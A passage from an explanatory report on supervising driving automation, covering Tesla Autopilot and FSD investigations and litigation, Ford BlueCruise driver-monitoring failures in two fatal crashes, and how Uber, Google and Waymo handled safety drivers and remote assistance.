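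Crash rates can also differ in the severity of the crashes they count. NHTSA notes that Tesla's rates typically include only crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. Comparing them with a rate that includes milder crashes would considerably overstate Tesla's relative safety.

Tesla and NHTSA could both be right about their main claims. Autopilot might reduce crashes overall, for example by keeping tired drivers in their lanes, and still cause avoidable deaths because it lets other drivers stop watching the road. An overall reduction in crashes would therefore not show that the driver monitoring was adequate, and NHTSA's finding of a defect does not show that drivers using Autopilot would have been safer without it.

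### The 2023 recall and whether it worked

On December 12, 2023, Tesla filed recall 23V838 for 2,031,220 cars, which covered every US model with any version of Autopilot. Tesla sent the remedy as an over-the-air software update. By January 2026, it had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or almost 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five parts of the remedy. Tesla made attention warnings larger and, on the Model 3 and Model Y, moved them closer to the driver's line of sight. Autopilot began to monitor drivers more closely just after they switched it on, and to require more attention as they approached traffic lights and stop signs off highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings could lose Autopilot for a week. To reduce mode confusion, Tesla added an optional setting in which turning the wheel would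 cancel cruise control along with Autosteer, so that the car slowed noticeably.

NHTSA closed EA22-002 on April 25, 2024, and the same day opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked. It knew of 20 crashes in updated cars, including nine frontal collisions. Its test center had compared cars before and after the update with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began. The setting meant to prevent mode confusion was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the stricter monitoring after releasing it.

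The crash count is the weakest of these objections. NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types in the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month. The later count of 20 in roughly four and a half months is a lower rate, but it was preliminary and included only updated cars, so the figures aren't comparable. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy, which a proper comparison would need.

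The test result is more worrying because it doesn't depend on crash reporting. If covering the camera leaves a driver with the old warnings, the recall has not fixed the weakness of relying on torque, at least for that driver. In Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, Koopman said Tesla had looked for the smallest remedy it could get away with. The tests can't show whether that was Tesla's motive. NHTSA asked Tesla whether it had tried the changes on human participants and whether it had predicted how many crashes they would prevent. The agency does not appear to have published a conclusion by early December 2026.

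### The Benavides verdict

In a Florida lawsuit, a jury had to divide responsibility between a distracted driver and Tesla, which relied on him to supervise the car. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

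Tesla argued that McGee was solely to blame. He admitted he was wrong to be distracted, and he had his foot on the accelerator, which prevented Autopilot from braking. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's technology had failed and that the name "Autopilot" misled drivers. Tesla had refused their pretrial offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

In August 2025, the jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla’s posttrial motions* (2026) records that Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026 to set the verdict aside.

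Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July 2026, several groups filed briefs supporting it. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment, and stresses that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would create a legal duty to install features not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of the three states want the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was pending in August 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

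The Chamber's objection raises a fair question about what Tesla should have installed by 2019. NHTSA's comparison with other manufacturers doesn't settle it, because the agency made the comparison several years after Tesla built McGee's car.

The verdict concerns one crash, so it is poor evidence of how safe Autopilot is in general. It does show that a court can find a driver mainly responsible and still hold the company partly liable, even though the company relied on the driver to supervise. In Tempe, by contrast, prosecutors charged only the safety driver. If the verdict stands, companies will have a stronger financial reason to check whether their customers are supervising.

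### Investigations of Full Self-Driving (Supervised)

NHTSA has two major investigations of FSD, and both ask whether the system gives drivers a reasonable chance to supervise it.

One investigation concerns poor visibility. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and glare, fog and dust can impair them. When Tesla began to phase out radar in 2021, it added software to detect when the cameras could no longer see well enough. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which this software appears to have failed. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect the problem or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla calculated that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. Tesla also described gaps in its data that NHTSA believes could have led the company to report too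 few crashes.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded this investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically comes before a recall. It now covers about 3.2 million cars. Glare and fog that obscure the cameras' view may also hinder the driver, and a driver who can still see the road may not realize that the cameras are impaired.

In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) suggested that the drivers may not have known they were responsible for intervening. The agency asked Tesla why it had changed a warning about degraded performance from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. It also questioned Tesla about 15 public statements. In one, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, answered a driver who had asked whether texting was now possible: "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". In another, Musk praised a video of someone making espresso while FSD drove.

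Tesla's website says in a footnote that FSD requires active supervision. A driver who has seen both the footnote and the espresso video has received incompatible instructions, and the video's is more appealing. NHTSA has only asked whether the statements are accurate, and has not found that they caused any of the nine crashes. Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026.

NHTSA opened the other investigation, into traffic violations, in October 2025 (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). It covers about 2.88 million cars and followed 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In most of the reports, FSD drove through a red light or entered a lane for oncoming traffic. Some cars stopped at the light, then moved off while it was still red. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable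 fault. Tesla has since taken action there.

Many of the 58 reports are complaints by owners, and it is hard to estimate frequency from the total without knowing the number of miles driven. But the investigation raises a problem that better driver monitoring can't solve. If a car waiting at a red light suddenly pulls out, an attentive driver may have too little time to stop it. NHTSA is therefore examining whether FSD's unexpected maneuvers "forestall the driver's supervision". In Koopman's terms, such a maneuver is a misbehavior rather than a limitation.

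Tesla asked for more time to respond in January 2026. It had searched its records for words that might describe a traffic violation and still had 8,313 to review by hand, according to a log published by NHTSA (2026). Neither FSD investigation appears to have led to a recall or been closed by early December 2026.

An open investigation does not establish a defect, and NHTSA has recently closed two others without a recall. One concerned Actually Smart Summon, which drives a parked car to its owner. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* (2026) reports that the incidents caused only minor property damage and that Tesla had released six updates. The other concerned unexpected braking in 695,000 cars. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed that investigation in July 2026 because the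 agency had seen little evidence of danger to drivers.

### The Katy crash

A crash with driver assistance switched on can also have little to do with the driver failing to supervise the system. On June 19, 2026, a Model 3 in Katy, Texas, drove straight through an intersection where the road ended and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver said the car was in self-driving mode, and early news coverage focused on that claim.

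FSD was on, but data from the car showed that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The car was traveling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving work, had described the override within days of the crash. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) quotes him as saying that the driver was still pressing the pedal after the impact.

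Police arrested the driver for manslaughter on July 1, and he had not entered a plea by mid-July, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not determined the probable cause of the crash or explained why the driver pressed the accelerator. He might have meant to brake, and it would then matter whether he was reacting to something FSD had done.

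On the evidence so far, the Katy crash differs from those in Williston and Culver City, where the machine needed correcting and the driver did nothing. The Katy driver's own command produced the speed, and a camera confirming that he was watching the road would not have prevented that. A safeguard against this kind of crash would have to limit the driver's input, for instance by restricting sudden full acceleration on a residential street. That would give the machine some authority over its supervisor, reversing the usual arrangement.

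## Monitoring drivers' attention and the Ford BlueCruise crashes

A camera aimed at the driver's face gives better evidence of attention than a torque sensor in the steering wheel. Ford uses such a camera in BlueCruise, its Level 2 system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. In early 2024, two Fords in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people. Both cars' monitoring systems had rated the driver as attentive for the last five seconds before the crash.

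### How a camera checks for attention

A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to estimate whether a driver is attentive, and alerts drivers who seem not to be. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the system in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, the electric SUV model involved in both crashes. A camera on the steering column films the driver, and software estimates head position and gaze direction, then assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the instrument display, the center touchscreen, a side window or the footwell. The system counts drivers as looking at the road only when their gaze is assigned to the windshield.

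When the driver has looked away from the road for five seconds without a break, the car displays a warning and sounds a chime. If the driver is already looking at the instrument display, where the warning appears, the chime comes three seconds later. A driver who still doesn't look up gets a continuous sound and an alert they can feel. Finally, the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a complete stop.

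The system's estimate of gaze direction can be off by as much as 4.1 degrees, or about 2.6 inches at the bottom of the windshield. Better cameras could reduce that error, but they would still measure only where the eyes point. The software can barely distinguish a driver who is planning dinner while looking at the highway from one who is checking for stopped cars. A camera also cannot identify a driver who sees an obstacle but expects the car to brake, as some of Volvo's drivers did.

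The Mach-E's camera system also isn't designed to detect drowsiness or intoxication. Ford has a separate feature that looks for drowsiness in how a person steers, but it can't work while the car is steering itself. The camera therefore mostly provides evidence about whether the driver is watching, which is only one of the conditions for relying on a human as a backup.

### San Antonio and Philadelphia

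On February 24, 2024, at 9:48 p.m., a Honda CR-V was stopped in the center lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, for reasons investigators could not determine. A Ford Mach-E approached it at about 75 mph, 5 mph over the limit, while the Ford's driver followed directions on the touchscreen to a charging station. The road was straight and lit, at least some of the Honda's lights were probably on, and the NTSB calculates that the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford hit the Honda and killed the Honda's driver.

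Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a Mach-E traveling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia hit a Hyundai Elantra and pushed it into a Toyota Prius. The Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the Elantra's driver had stopped behind it to help. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out.

In both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away before the impact. The cars failed to react partly because of how Ford designed BlueCruise. Above 65 mph, its cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told investigators that sensors can mistake distant signs and overpasses for stopped vehicles, and that sudden, needless braking endangers the traffic behind. Uber had a similar concern in Tempe.

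Automatic emergency braking (AEB) could still respond at these speeds, but Ford said it would not expect AEB of that generation to recognize a stationary vehicle with enough confidence at night and at highway speed. The driver was therefore the only safeguard Ford could reasonably count on. The owner's manual warned that AEB might have difficulty detecting unlit vehicles at night, but it didn't mention that the cruise control would not respond to stationary vehicles above 65 mph.

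### A glance that reset the timer

The monitoring system in the San Antonio car recorded the driver's gaze five times a second. These are the last five seconds, as reconstructed by the NTSB:

| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | Duration (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Touchscreen | 1.4 |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Touchscreen | 1.6 |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 |
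| 1.2 to 0.2 | Touchscreen | 1.0 |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 |

He looked at the road for one second out of five, yet the software rated him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and issued no alert. This happened because looking at the windshield for 0.2 seconds normally reset the five-second timer. A driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat this for the whole trip without an alert. That driver would be watching the road 4% of the time and, at 75 mph, would travel more than 500 feet between glances.

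People can sometimes spot a hazard in a fifth of a second, but mainly when they expect one. The NTSB cites experiments in which people detected obvious hazards in video clips lasting less than half a second when half of the clips contained a hazard. When only 1% of the clips contained one, people missed 57% of the hazards. The second result is probably the better guide to what a driver would notice on a quiet highway at night, with little reason to expect a parked car in the center lane.

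The driver had also received alerts 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each after he had looked away for at least five seconds. Neither alert escalated, so he evidently looked up both times, but he then went back to the touchscreen. The agency estimated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. He may well have believed it, since he had looked up three times in the last five seconds and the car had not alerted him in that time.

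### A phone held in front of the road

In Philadelphia, the system recorded the driver looking through the windshield for the last five seconds before impact and rated her as attentive with high confidence. But a photograph it took two seconds before impact shows her left hand around a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB thinks the object was probably a phone.

Investigators tested whether the system could mistake a phone for the road. In a parked Mach-E, they adjusted the seat and steering wheel until a volunteer's position matched the photograph. The volunteer looked at several markers and at a phone, held first upright and then sideways, while investigators noted which zone the software chose:

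| Where the volunteer looked | Zone chosen by the software |
|---|---|
| Top of the steering wheel, no phone | Instruments |
| Markers on the windshield | Windshield |
| Markers just below the windshield | Instruments, with one exception |
| Phone held upright | Windshield |
| Phone held sideways | Windshield |

The exception was one marker that made the reading switch between the two zones while the volunteer held the phone sideways. The software estimated the angle of the eyes quite well, but it couldn't detect that something was blocking the driver's view. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it can't film an object between the top of the wheel and the windshield.

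The test used one volunteer, who was three inches taller than the driver. It shows that the driver could have read a phone without getting an alert, but not that she did. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and investigators could not examine the phone for other activity. The system had alerted her for looking away 26 seconds before impact. The NTSB infers that she then held the phone where it wouldn't cause another alert, which is plausible, but one photograph can't show her intentions.

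### Alcohol, speed and emergency braking

Better monitoring might not have prevented the Philadelphia crash. The NTSB estimates that the driver's blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per deciliter, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08, and she also tested positive for cannabis. Even without a phone, a drunk driver might have failed to react. She also had less time to react than the driver in San Antonio. The Elantra would have been visible for about five seconds at her speed, or nearly eight at the speed limit, and a car that swerved around it at the last moment may have hidden it for part of that time.

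The San Antonio crash is a better test of the monitoring system because police found no sign that the Ford driver was intoxicated, and he was barely speeding. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas limit, which might explain why he had stopped.

BlueCruise also made it easy to speed. Ford offered a setting that tied the cruising speed to the posted limit, but drivers didn't have to use it, and they could set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. The Philadelphia car was going more than 20 mph over, so the setting was evidently off.

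The cars' automatic emergency braking (AEB) never engaged. In Philadelphia, the combined radar and camera data first showed the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0; braking required a confidence of 5. This model had done well in official AEB tests, but in those tests it approached stopped vehicles at no more than about 50 mph. A US standard that will apply to most new cars from September 2029 requires them to avoid hitting stopped vehicles at up to 62 mph, including at night, and to apply the brakes at up to 90 mph.

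Such brakes might have done more than a better camera, because they don't depend on the driver noticing anything. In an NTSB example, a car's brakes come on just in time to stop from 62 mph. If they came on at the same distance from the obstacle at 74 mph, the car would hit it at about 39 mph, and the risk of a serious or fatal injury would fall from roughly 76% to below 1%. The standard doesn't require braking that early at 74 mph, so this isn't a prediction.

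The agency attributed both crashes mainly to drivers who were distracted because they relied too much on the automation, with alcohol as a further cause in Philadelphia. It found that Ford's lax speed control contributed to the Philadelphia crash and that the car's inability to detect the Honda contributed to the San Antonio crash. The agency did not mention driver monitoring in either statement of probable cause, although it criticized Ford's monitoring system at length in its findings. After the Mountain View crash, by contrast, it had listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring as a contributing factor.

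### Stricter tests of driver monitoring

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes safety ratings, sets tougher conditions for its top scores. The NTSB compares them with Ford's system:

| | 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Longest look away before an alert | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Alert after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
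| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the steering wheel | Not detected | Must be detected in specified positions |

These rules fix the most obvious fault, because a driver could no longer satisfy the system with a string of tiny glances. It is unclear whether they would have prevented the San Antonio crash. The driver looked away for well over 10 of the last 30 seconds, but a two-second look at the road would have restarted the count. He may have looked at the road for that long in the three seconds between the second alert and the start of the detailed recording. If he did, his later looks at the touchscreen would have brought the new count to only four seconds. A stricter system might have issued another alert, but he had already had two and gone back to the touchscreen.

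Euro NCAP's rule on phones only covers positions up to just below the driver's view through the windshield. A system could apparently pass and still misread a phone held slightly higher, as Ford's did in the test with the volunteer.

In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, published its own tests for Level 2 systems in 2024. Testers check how accurately the system tracks the driver's head and eyes, and whether it reacts when the driver holds a phone-sized object. They also try to fool it, for instance by hanging a weight on the steering wheel. IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports both rated BlueCruise favorably compared with other companies' systems, which suggests the Mach-E's flaws are not unusually bad for the industry.

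Both sets of tests are voluntary. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026, but the United States has no equivalent rule. The NTSB asked NHTSA in 2020 to help develop standards for driver monitoring and then make them mandatory. In late 2025, NHTSA was still presenting early research results.

### What the NTSB asked of Ford

In April 2026, the NTSB (2026) made two recommendations to Ford for new vehicles. It wants Ford's monitoring to add up short distractions, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it, and time alerts to minimize how long drivers look away from the road. It also wants BlueCruise to limit speeding sensibly and to work only when automatic emergency braking is on. Drivers could turn the braking off while using BlueCruise, though neither driver in these crashes had done so. The NTSB also asked NHTSA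 to require similar monitoring in every new car with Level 2 features.

Ford's explanations during the investigation were about the car's braking. Ford said it had to balance the risk of missing a stopped vehicle against the risk of braking unnecessarily, and that its approach was consistent with the industry's. This is a fair defense of the sensors, but it doesn't explain why Ford let a 0.2-second glance reset the timer. A company that knows its sensors may miss a stopped car at 75 mph has more reason to check carefully that the driver is watching.

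Ford also lacked a good way to learn about its drivers' failures. It found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an online forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later, when investigators called. Its cars sent it data on eyes-off-road alerts but not on whether the airbags had gone off. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford reported 35 incidents with Level 2 systems to NHTSA, while Tesla, whose cars report many crashes automatically, filed 2,439. The NTSB concludes that the federal database probably misses many crashes. A company in Ford's position could count how often its drivers looked away but would struggle to work out how often that led to a crash.

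### Alerts, lockouts and drivers who adapt

Volvo's warnings stopped drivers from taking very long glances away from the road, which should help somewhat. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard and collided more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds and had no collisions. But these drivers were driving manually, so they knew the car wouldn't brake for them. Some drivers who received Volvo's warnings still expected the car to respond, and they hit the obstacle.

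Drivers also get used to alerts. In one study cited by the NTSB, drivers using a Level 2 system that required hands on the wheel received a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. Many may have come to treat the warning as a reminder to touch the wheel rather than a sign that they had done something wrong.

A lockout goes further and takes the automation away from a driver who ignores the alerts, as Tesla does. This gives drivers a reason to comply, but there is little evidence on whether it makes them better at responding to hazards. The timing of a lockout could matter a great deal. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and de Winter, 2018) describes a simulator study in which Merat and colleagues compared two ways of returning control to drivers. One car handed over at fixed intervals, and the other did so when the driver had looked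 away for too long. Drivers controlled the car better with the fixed schedule, probably because the other car handed over to people who were distracted and not ready to drive. Blocking the feature on the next trip instead would avoid that problem.

### Giving drivers something else to do

If drivers lose focus partly because they have too little to do, a small extra task might help. Mishler and Chen tested this in *Boring but Demanding* with 117 people who watched a 45-minute video of a simulated Level 2 drive. An oncoming car passed every two seconds, and about one in 20 crossed the centerline. Participants had to press the space bar when they saw a car cross.

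A third of the participants had no other task. Another third heard eight easy general-knowledge questions during the drive, such as whether January is the first month of the year. The rest heard eight questions about the road, such as whether the current speed limit was 55 mph.

People who heard the general-knowledge questions detected 98% of the hazards, compared with 94.5% in each of the other groups. They missed 2% instead of 5.5%, a large improvement from only eight questions. Average response times rose from 1.03 to 1.11 seconds over the drive, and the questions did not significantly affect this increase.

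Questions about the road didn't help. Mishler and Chen suggest that these questions kept people engaged but also competed for their visual attention, so the two effects canceled out. The signs were on the right side of the road, while the hazards came from the opposite lane. They conclude that both boredom and depleted attention contribute to the vigilance decrement, which fits the mixed results of earlier experiments.

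A carmaker should be cautious about copying this. The researchers never asked a question while a hazard was present, but a real car that hasn't detected a hazard can't avoid doing so. Hazards appeared about every 40 seconds, far more often than on a real highway. Participants knew that spotting hazards was their only task. A driver also wouldn't learn from a question about January that the car isn't going to brake.

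The type of task matters too. Earlier studies found that brief, occasional tasks helped truck drivers and air traffic controllers, while continuous tasks that burden memory reduced vigilance. These findings don't support letting drivers use their phones.

### Changing the job

Cabrall and colleagues sorted proposals for keeping supervisors engaged into six groups, then checked how often influential research on automation recommended each one:

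| Approach | Example | Share of studies | Evidence from the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the supervising role | Either the person drives or the machine does | Under 5% | Drivers using Autopilot showed signs of complacency |
| Automate less | Return control to the person from time to time | About 50% | People monitored better afterward |
| Make the driver feel more involved | Let the driver and the car steer together | Under 20% | Safer, steadier driving in a simulator |
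| Train, select or reward drivers | Award points for good driving | About 50% | More cooperative driving in a simulator |
| Support the driver's understanding | Show clearly what the automation is doing | About 70% or more | Recommended after drivers failed to respond in emergencies |
| Use the surroundings | Show how the car is moving relative to traffic | About 70% or more | Better vigilance in a simulator with a more natural display |

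The shares reflect what researchers recommend and are a poor guide to what works. The two most popular approaches mostly involve better displays, which are easier to add to a car than it is to change how the driver and the car divide the work. Several of the studies also measured something other than how drivers respond to a sudden hazard. For example, awarding points for polite lane changes may not help a driver who is approaching a stopped car.

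Shared steering is promising because it gives the driver a reason to stay involved. The NTSB cites research in which drivers were more engaged when the system kept to the center of the lane less precisely and let them correct it easily. BlueCruise allows small corrections, but this is of little use when the driver's hands are off the wheel. Carmakers have tended to move away from shared steering. In another study, drivers did more things unrelated to driving with a newer system that could steer for longer without a break than with an older one from the same company.

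Avoiding the supervising role is the least popular recommendation, but drivers may lose less safety by it than they would expect. IIHS compared Nissan and BMW vehicles that had Level 2 features with similar ones that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. The Level 2 vehicles did not have lower crash rates. The models dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems might do better, but IIHS concluded that Level 2 was mainly a convenience. A carmaker could therefore drop Level 2 and keep automatic emergency braking, but a company testing an unfinished automated driving system on public roads still needs someone to supervise it.

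## Test fleets after Tempe: larger crews, remote assistance and driverless cars

Companies that test automated driving can deal with an unreliable supervisor by improving the supervision or by building a car that is safe without it. Uber improved its supervision after the Tempe crash. Google had decided years earlier not to rely on its customers as supervisors, and Waymo, the successor to its self-driving project, now carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel.

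### Uber's return to the road

Uber resumed testing on public roads on December 20, 2018, nine months after the crash. The NTSB describes what had changed:

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Top test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off while the automation drove | On |
| Uber's own emergency braking | Delayed by a second, then used only if it could prevent the crash | Immediate, even if it could only soften the impact |
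| Check on the driver's gaze | Occasional review of videos | Chime after several seconds of looking away, and a report to a supervisor |
| Longest time at the wheel | 10 hours, with a break after 4.5 | 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |

Uber and Volvo resolved the conflict between their braking systems by moving Uber's radars to another frequency and deciding which system takes priority when both command the brakes. The problem was evidently solvable, but Uber had until then relied on its operators' attention instead of fixing it.

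Uber removed the one-second delay gradually, checking for false alarms as it went. It reported no increase in needless braking, but only at speeds up to 25 mph, so this doesn't show that it could have removed the delay at 45 mph without causing more.

The lower speed may have helped more than anything else. With the braking force that police measured in Tempe, a car needs about 74 feet to stop from 45 mph and about 23 feet from 25 mph. Driving slowly gives the driver, the software and the pedestrian more time to react, but it also makes the test less informative. When the NTSB finished its report in November 2019, Uber was still confining its cars to a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters.

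A second person strongly deters the driver from watching television, but their value in catching failures is harder to estimate. If two people each missed one failure in ten, and their misses were unrelated, both would miss one in a hundred. The real improvement is probably well short of tenfold, because a pedestrian in dark clothes is hard for both of them to see, and both have watched the car handle the same streets. The person in the passenger seat also has to record events, and can only shout a warning, which uses up time.

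The gaze monitor addresses misconduct too, because it now reports each long look away to a supervisor, who examines the video. It does less to counter the vigilance decrement, and a break after two hours still comes long after the decrement has set in.

Uber also changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed and to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software recognized the pedestrian 290 feet away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber already knew the details of the crash, so the simulation shows little more than that Uber had fixed this particular failure.

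Uber set up a safety department separate from the engineers developing the system, and let any employee request a halt to testing. Uber never tested these changes for long at ordinary speeds, because it agreed to sell the self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, in December 2020.

### How well trained drivers perform

Other developers can follow the voluntary guidance from AVSC and SAE International, including J3018, on choosing, training and monitoring safety drivers. California makes some of this compulsory. The California Code of Regulations' *Autonomous Vehicle Test Driver Training Program* (2024 version) requires companies to train their test drivers in the technology they are testing and to send the state a course outline, which doesn't show how many failures the drivers catch.

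California tightened its rules in April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test first with a safety driver in the car and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. It must drive 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, and prepare a structured safety case.

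The best argument for safety drivers is that test fleets have driven many millions of miles with few serious crashes. Companies with California testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025 alone, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). This record is some evidence that safety drivers help, since there would have been many more serious crashes if the cars often needed them and they were generally useless. But it measures the car and driver together, so improvements in the cars could hide a decline in the drivers' performance. It also covers far too few miles to show much about deaths.

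Waymo has published something closer to a direct test. In 2020, it listed all 18 contacts its cars had made with another vehicle, person or object during about 6 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all of those miles with a trained driver at the wheel. Waymo also simulated what would have happened if its drivers had not taken over when they did, and counted another 29 contacts that they had apparently prevented. These figures don't yield a miss probability, though, because in many of the 18 contacts another vehicle ran into the Waymo, and even a perfect supervisor could have done little about that.

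California is also replacing its disengagement reports with reports of events such as system failures and hard braking. The California DMV proposed to define hard braking as slowing at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, with some further conditions. Drivers who hesitate to take over are less likely to make these figures look good, since they will probably have to brake harder. None of the proposed measures counts the failures that a driver missed.

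### Google's abandoned highway product

Google saw supervisors become inattentive before any of the crashes described so far. In 2012, its software drove well enough on freeways that the company lent cars to employees from outside the project. The employees promised in writing to watch the road at all times and knew that cameras were filming them. Google later described one employee who turned around while the car was going 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone.

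John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that other testers had napped, put on makeup or used their phones. They also found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them. Google dropped the product and set out to build a car that would not need its passengers' help.

These are anecdotes, and Google didn't publish how many employees behaved this way or for how long. By 2017, Waymo also had a commercial reason to criticize supervised driving, which its competitors were selling. But Volvo's test-track experiments later produced similar evidence, and Google's volunteers had received the usual company warnings. Google had cameras in its cars, as Uber did in Tempe, and acted on what they recorded.

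Google stopped relying on ordinary users to supervise its cars but kept using trained safety drivers to test them. These employees would supervise only until the car was ready, whereas users would have had to supervise the finished product indefinitely.

### Stopping without a driver

When a driverless car fails, it usually has to stop somewhere reasonably safe, which engineers call reaching a minimal risk condition. The car first has to detect the problem, such as a broken sensor or rain heavier than it can handle. It then has to choose a place to stop and get there using whatever still works, so developers install backup brakes, steering and power.

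The right place to stop depends on the situation. A car that stops in its lane on a quiet street may only annoy people, but on a freeway it becomes an obstacle like the one the Ford hit in San Antonio. Moving out of the lane can be worse than staying in it. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

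Detection is harder still, because software can't respond to a problem it doesn't recognize. Uber's system reported no fault before the Tempe crash. Even a car that detects a hazard may not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers Waymo cars that, on faster roads, might slow down for a flooded lane and then drive into it. According to NHTSA, Waymo had no permanent fix at first, so it updated its maps and kept the cars away from more kinds of bad weather.

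### Remote assistance and remote driving

Remote staff can either assist a driverless car or drive it themselves. In remote assistance, the car drives itself and a person gives it information or advice. A car waiting behind a delivery truck might send a query about whether the truck is parked, and the assistant might answer or suggest a path around it. The car keeps monitoring for hazards and waits if no answer comes. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes over a wireless link.

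This distinction matters for the safety argument because a remote driver is a human backup who must also deal with signal delay and possible connection failure. At 65 mph, a car travels 48 feet during a half-second delay. In the 1960s, Ferrell and Sheridan's solution to signal delay was much like remote assistance.

California has also moved in this direction. When the state first allowed tests with an empty driver's seat in 2018, it still required someone to actively supervise the car, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *California Allows Autonomous Test Vehicles to Operate without a Driver* (2018). The California DMV (2025) later proposed that its definition of a test vehicle no longer mention continuous supervision by a test driver or remote operator. The 2026 rules set qualifications for remote drivers and remote assistants, and require companies to answer calls from emergency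 crews within 30 seconds.

Remote assistance still leaves room for human error. An assistant who wrongly tells a car that a closed lane is open could cause a crash, unless the car can detect the mistake. Staff can also get too many requests at once. In December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stood still in the streets. Waymo said that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation first, and that the surge of requests caused delays. A developer therefore can't use demand on an average day to work out how many assistants it needs.

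### Waymo's driverless record

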